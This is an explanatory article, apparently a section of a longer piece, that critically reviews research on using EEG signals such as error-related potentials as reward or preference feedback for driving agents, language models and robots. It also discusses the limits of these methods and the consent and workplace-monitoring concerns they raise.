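| Ranking good options | Not possible from error signals alone, unless the person regards the less preferred option as a mistake | Direct, by choosing between them |
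| Reviewing a judgement | The person can't take back a reaction and doesn't normally see how the decoder read it | The person can replay the clips, correct an answer or decline to give one |
| Access for people who cannot press keys | Needs no movement, but does need sight, attention and calibration | Needs a substitute such as speech, a switch or eye tracking |

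## Does it work for driving, language and use outside the laboratory?

Researchers have tried brain-based feedback on driving and on language models, but with signals other than the ErrP. Outside the laboratory, companies have begun to record workers' brain activity for robot training but have not yet shown that it helps.

### What the drivers' brains responded to

*Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* comes from the University of Technology Sydney and appeared at CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference. Participants drove a simulated car themselves rather than watching an agent drive. They used a virtual-reality headset, a steering wheel and pedals while 64 electrodes recorded their EEG.

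In the main scenario, drivers followed another car at up to 8 metres per second. The researchers told them that a third car was close behind, which discouraged them from hanging back. Every few seconds the car in front braked without warning. The researchers extracted the EEG around the start of each braking event and discarded the epoch if eye tracking showed that the driver had not been looking at the car in front.

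The average response peaked about 392 milliseconds after the car in front began to brake. That makes it a P3, the response to surprising or significant events, and not strictly an ErrP. The paper says that it "leverages ErrP", but the drivers were responding to the braking, and nobody had made a mistake.

In the comparison sessions, people only steered while a program handled acceleration and braking, and the P3 was much smaller. The researchers take the larger P3 in the other sessions as a sign of greater mental effort. Preparing to press the pedal may also have contributed, because they measured the P3 at the top of the head, where electrodes pick up activity related to movement, according to the paper's supplement. Either explanation is discouraging for training by observation, since the signal shrank when a machine took over the braking.

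### A reward with nobody watching

To avoid recording EEG throughout training, the researchers trained a small neural network to predict the response from the view of the road. They called a response high if its peak-to-peak amplitude exceeded 1.7 microvolts, a threshold that split the training examples evenly. The network took in a short sequence of images with every pixel labelled as "car", "road" or another category. The network correctly predicted whether the response was high or low 82% of the time.

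That is surprisingly accurate, because background activity in a single epoch usually varies by more than 1.7 microvolts. Many of the labels should therefore be partly noise, which can't be predicted from an image of a road. One possible explanation is that the researchers split the data at random, which puts epochs from the same drivers in both the training and test sets. If some people followed closely and also had large responses, the network could have learned to recognise their driving style. Testing it on drivers left out of the training data would have ruled this out.

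The simulated car then learned by ordinary reinforcement learning. At each step it received

reward = −p + driving rewards

where p is the predicted probability of a high response. The driving rewards included −100 for a collision and a term for the *time gap* T, the distance to the car in front divided by the agent's own speed.

| Time gap | Reward before weighting |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 second | −1/T, but never below −10 |
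| 1 to 2 seconds | T |
| More than 2 seconds | −T, but never below −10 |

At 8 metres per second, following at 12 metres gives a gap of 1.5 seconds and a reward of 1.5, while following at 4 metres gives a gap of half a second and a reward of −2. The brain-based penalty never exceeds 1 per step, but it can rise before anything has gone wrong. The paper presents this earlier signal as an advantage over ErrPs, which occur only after an error.

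The minus sign penalizes the car for whatever produces a strong response, but people responded most strongly when they had to brake for the car in front, and braking was the right thing to do. The participants never saw the agent drive, so the penalty doesn't measure what they thought of its driving. At most, it teaches the car to avoid situations that people found demanding. The network was also trained only on moments when the car in front braked, but it scored every moment of the drive during the agent's training.

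### How well the car drove

The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by 0.6 for each collision. The researchers trained five models with each method and tested them in a simulated town that was not used in training. In another scenario, the car had to turn left across oncoming traffic that did not give way.

| Training method | Driving score, braking | Driving score, left turn |
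|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 |
| With a reward model from clicked preferences | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 |
| With the predicted brain response | 79 ± 31 | 57 ± 10 |

If the spreads are standard deviations over five models, the gain of 63 points over standard reinforcement learning in the braking scenario is almost four standard errors, which chance alone is unlikely to produce. The gain of 12 points in the left turn is just over one standard error. The lead over clicked preferences is about 0.6 standard errors in both scenarios, so the experiment doesn't show that brain signals work better than clicks.

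The reported spreads need checking. The paper gives the percentage of the route completed in the braking scenario as 85 ± 43, but five runs averaging 85% can't have a standard deviation above about 40.

Using brain signals did not clearly save labour either. For the clicked preferences, three people compared 2,000 pairs of two-second clips, which took about ten hours. For the EEG data, 20 people each drove four braking sessions of about six minutes, or eight hours in total. That total excludes the left-turn sessions, the time spent fitting 64 electrodes, and the sessions of 12 more volunteers whose data the researchers left out because of motion sickness or too little engagement.

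The network's only input is the scene, so its output may be no more than a warning that the car in front is close, which a programmer could write without EEG data. A control with shuffled EEG labels would show how much the drivers' brain signals contributed. The researchers acknowledge that their network works only for the scenario it was trained on.

### Reading film reviews with electrodes on

In *Cognitive Feedback*, Harada and Oseki (2025) tried to replace the explicit labels that developers use to train language models. Their method, Cognitive Preference Optimization, uses the EEG of people reading two texts to infer which text is better.

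The data came from an existing public dataset in which 12 people read about 400 sentences from film reviews, one at a time, and tried to work out whether each was positive, negative or neutral. An eye tracker recorded when each person looked at each word, and the EEG from that time was converted into 840 numbers per word. This signal is not an ErrP, because the sentences contained no deliberate mistakes and the method does not involve detecting a response to one.

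The decoder was itself a language model, Llama-3-8B, adapted to produce a score instead of the next word. It received the words and the EEG data, and learned to score positive sentences above neutral and negative ones. The table shows how often it ranked a pair of new sentences correctly.

| Input to the decoder | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 79.3% | 79.1% |
| Text and EEG | 82.9% | 81.6% |
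| Text and random noise | 75.4% | 77.4% |

The EEG improved accuracy by 3.6 and 2.5 percentage points, while random numbers in its place made the decoder worse. So the recordings probably contained some useful information, but most of the accuracy came from the text. Some of the useful information in the EEG may have come from eye movements, since the time a person spent looking at a word determined which stretch of EEG went into that word's list. Pairing each sentence with the EEG from a different sentence would have been a stricter control than random numbers.

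In every training pair, the "preferred" sentence was the one labelled positive in the dataset, so the decoder did not learn what the readers preferred. Someone can recognise that a review is positive and still prefer to read a negative one.

Harada and Oseki then used the decoder's choices to train a small language model, GPT-2-large, to write positive reviews. They used *direct preference optimization*, which needs no separate reward model. It treats

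R(y) = β log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

as the reward of a text y, where π(y) is the probability that the model now gives the text, π₀(y) is the probability before this training, and β sets the scale. Training adjusts the model until these rewards, put into the Bradley–Terry formula, make the chosen text the likely winner of each pair. If the decoder picks the wrong text, the model becomes more likely to write like that text.

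To compare EEG with explicit feedback, Harada and Oseki had human ratings of only 47 sentences, which gave 506 pairs. They trained one model on the pairs ranked by the human ratings and another on the same pairs ranked by the EEG decoder. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged which of the two wrote more positively. The model trained with EEG did about as well as the one trained on ratings, or slightly better.

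But a model trained with the text-only decoder performed similarly, so the experiment doesn't show that the brain signals improved the trained model. The EEG method also still needed labels. The researchers trained each decoder on about 360 labelled examples, nine-tenths of the 400 sentences, whereas the explicit feedback came from 47.

One of the trained model's outputs shows how narrow the goal was. The prompt was the opening of a negative review, which asks whether anyone really needs a 77-minute film on its subject. The model continued with "Absolutely!" and began praising the characters. This output counts as a success because the text became more positive, but a reader who wanted a coherent review would probably have preferred the original.

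### Where does an error in a text begin?

Decoding an ErrP requires knowing when the error happened. If an answer names the wrong capital city, eye tracking can show when the reader reaches that word. But people usually spend only about a quarter of a second on a word, so an 800-millisecond epoch would also contain the responses to the next two or three words.

Many errors in a text are not located in any one word. An argument may leave out a case, so there is no wrong word for the reader to react to, and a program may look correct until somebody runs it. New Atlas introduces Neural Value Alignment with the example of an AI that receives a detailed prompt and does something related but wrong. A person might take several paragraphs to notice that, and the brain response would then come at the sentence where they noticed it, which could itself be correct.

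Decoding every word would also produce many false alarms. If a 500-word answer contained one wrong word and the decoder performed as it did in Maze, it would raise about 150 false alarms and have a 73% chance of catching the error. Even at the implanted electrodes' 5% false-alarm rate, there would be about 25.

Long physical tasks have a similar problem. Reinforcement learning can pass a late penalty back to earlier actions, but discounting weakens it with each step. With the driving study's discount factor of 0.95, a penalty that arrives 20 steps after the mistake counts for 36% of its full value, and one that arrives 100 steps later counts for 0.6%. Each correct step in between is penalized more than the mistake itself.

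An engineer could create a clear onset by showing the person a test result at a known moment, but this would make the observer unnecessary, as the lights did in the surgical study. For a long answer, it is simpler to let people read to the end and click the version they prefer.

### Thirteen studies, all in laboratories

*Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* is the best source on how close ErrPs are to practical use. It reviews 13 studies of people and robots sharing a task, all done in laboratories. Eight decoded ErrPs during the task, and the other five only analysed the recordings afterwards. Average accuracy ranged from 54% to 87.2%.

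In seven of the studies, the researchers programmed the robot to make errors, usually in 20% to 35% of trials. A robot that people work with should fail far less often, so a larger share of the detected errors would be false alarms. The review recommends tasks in which errors arise naturally, such as searching an area or assembling an object.

The study with the lowest accuracy shows how an unreliable decoder can be part of a useful system. A robot arm chose targets for drilling while a person supervised. If the decoder detected an ErrP, the person could correct the choice with a hand gesture, which sensors read from the person's arm muscles. The ErrP decoder was right only about 54% of the time in a test with two people, yet the robot ended up at the correct target in 97.3% of cases. The gestures, a form of explicit feedback, probably account for most of that success.

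Another study tested whether ErrPs could trigger an emergency stop when a robot in an assembly task crushed or dropped something or moved unexpectedly. Its participants had never worked with robots, and the review warns that experienced operators may respond differently. A decoder that works well in such an experiment therefore might not work well for the people who would use it.

### Recording workers in a warehouse

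In July 2026, a TechCrunch reporter visited a warehouse in San Leandro, California, where Encord produces training data for robots. InternetUA's *Мозкові хвилі стали наступним кроком до фізичного ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian version of the report, describes a worker pulling wooden blocks from a Jenga tower. He wore a headset built by Zander Labs, a German neurotechnology company, with a camera to record what he saw and sensors to record his brain activity.

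PCWPlus' *Agyhullámok segítségével tanítanák és tennék ügyesebbé a robotokat* (2026) explains that a person may realise a move was bad when a tower starts to wobble, before it falls. If software can detect that reaction and match it to the video, the training data could show which movement caused the problem. Brain activity might also reveal which parts of a task take the most concentration, so a robot could use a slower, more capable model for those parts.

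Unlike the people in the robot arm and panel experiments, the Jenga player is reacting to his own movements. Any ErrP would therefore be a response ErrP, and it would label a human demonstration rather than reflect a person's judgement of a robot's behaviour.

Encord calls the work a trial run, and there are no results yet. It plans to build a first dataset, test it on its customers' robot models and expand only if performance improves. PCWPlus states that nobody has shown a benefit for robot training. About ten robot trainers work at the site, though the report describes only one of them wearing the headset.

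Zander Labs makes broader claims in its own publicity. Its *Aligned Machines* offers to turn human cognition into "data, rewards, and signals" for robots, self-driving cars and personal AI. Its *2025 in Review* says the company has collected 1,000 EEG datasets and that these bring it closer to decoders that need no calibration. Such decoders would remove one of the method's biggest drawbacks, but the size of the collection doesn't show that they would be accurate on new people.

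### Electrodes, movement and time

EEG can need a lot of cleaning even when people are sitting down, as they were in the driving study. The researchers replaced the signals from bad electrodes with estimates from neighbouring ones and repaired noisy stretches. After independent component analysis, they discarded every source that a classifier rated less than 50% likely to come from the brain. They did all this after the sessions, but a live system would have to clean the signal quickly enough to keep up with the agent, perhaps while the person walks, lifts and talks.

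In *SAMANAI*, Zander Labs promises hardware that is quick to set up and highly mobile, for recording during real-world tasks. The company explains in *independent component classification* that its small EEG patch does not cover the whole scalp, so software can't fully map where on the head a signal is strongest. Such maps help to tell brain activity from eye and muscle activity, and without full ones the company relies on how signals change over time. A patch placed away from the front and centre of the scalp would also pick up less of the ErrP.

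McGuire and Moshfeghi (2025), in *On error classification from physiological signals within airborne environment*, cite earlier work that reliably detected error-related potentials with cheap consumer headsets in controlled settings. Dry electrodes are quicker to put on than gel ones but scored somewhat lower in Vukelić and colleagues' experiment. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* concludes that use around robots requires wireless EEG, fixed firmly enough not to interfere with the workspace.

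ErrPs can also weaken when people are bored or distracted, which better electrodes would not fix. In one study in the review, participants helped a robot find its way through a large virtual maze. Some became bored in the second half, and their ErrPs shrank. In another, people steered a robot arm while doing mental arithmetic, and harder sums also reduced their ErrPs. People are often bored or distracted during a working day. The driving study kept each session to about six minutes and allowed rests in between, which would be impractical during a warehouse shift.

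### A reaction that people can't withhold

People who give explicit feedback can decide what to reveal, and may give only a polite rating. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* describes ErrPs as unintentional and the systems that read them as monitoring brain activity that the user does not voluntarily control. Zander Labs advertises this, saying that it captures "instinctual cognitive responses". A worker can agree to wear a headset, but can't then choose which reactions it records or correct how the decoder interprets them.

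Participants in the driving study gave written consent and an ethics committee reviewed the research, but employees may find it harder to refuse to wear a headset. An employer could also learn more from the recordings than a robot needs, since a detected ErrP suggests that the worker noticed a mistake, and weaker ErrPs can accompany boredom. The review lists performance monitoring among the sources of psychological pressure that automation brings to work, and a headset that registers mistakes could easily add to that pressure.

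Consent also has to cover what happens after the recording. In the driving study, the network that predicted people's responses kept influencing the car's training long after they had taken off their headsets. A reward model built from clicks can also be used after people finish giving feedback, but those people at least chose each answer they gave.
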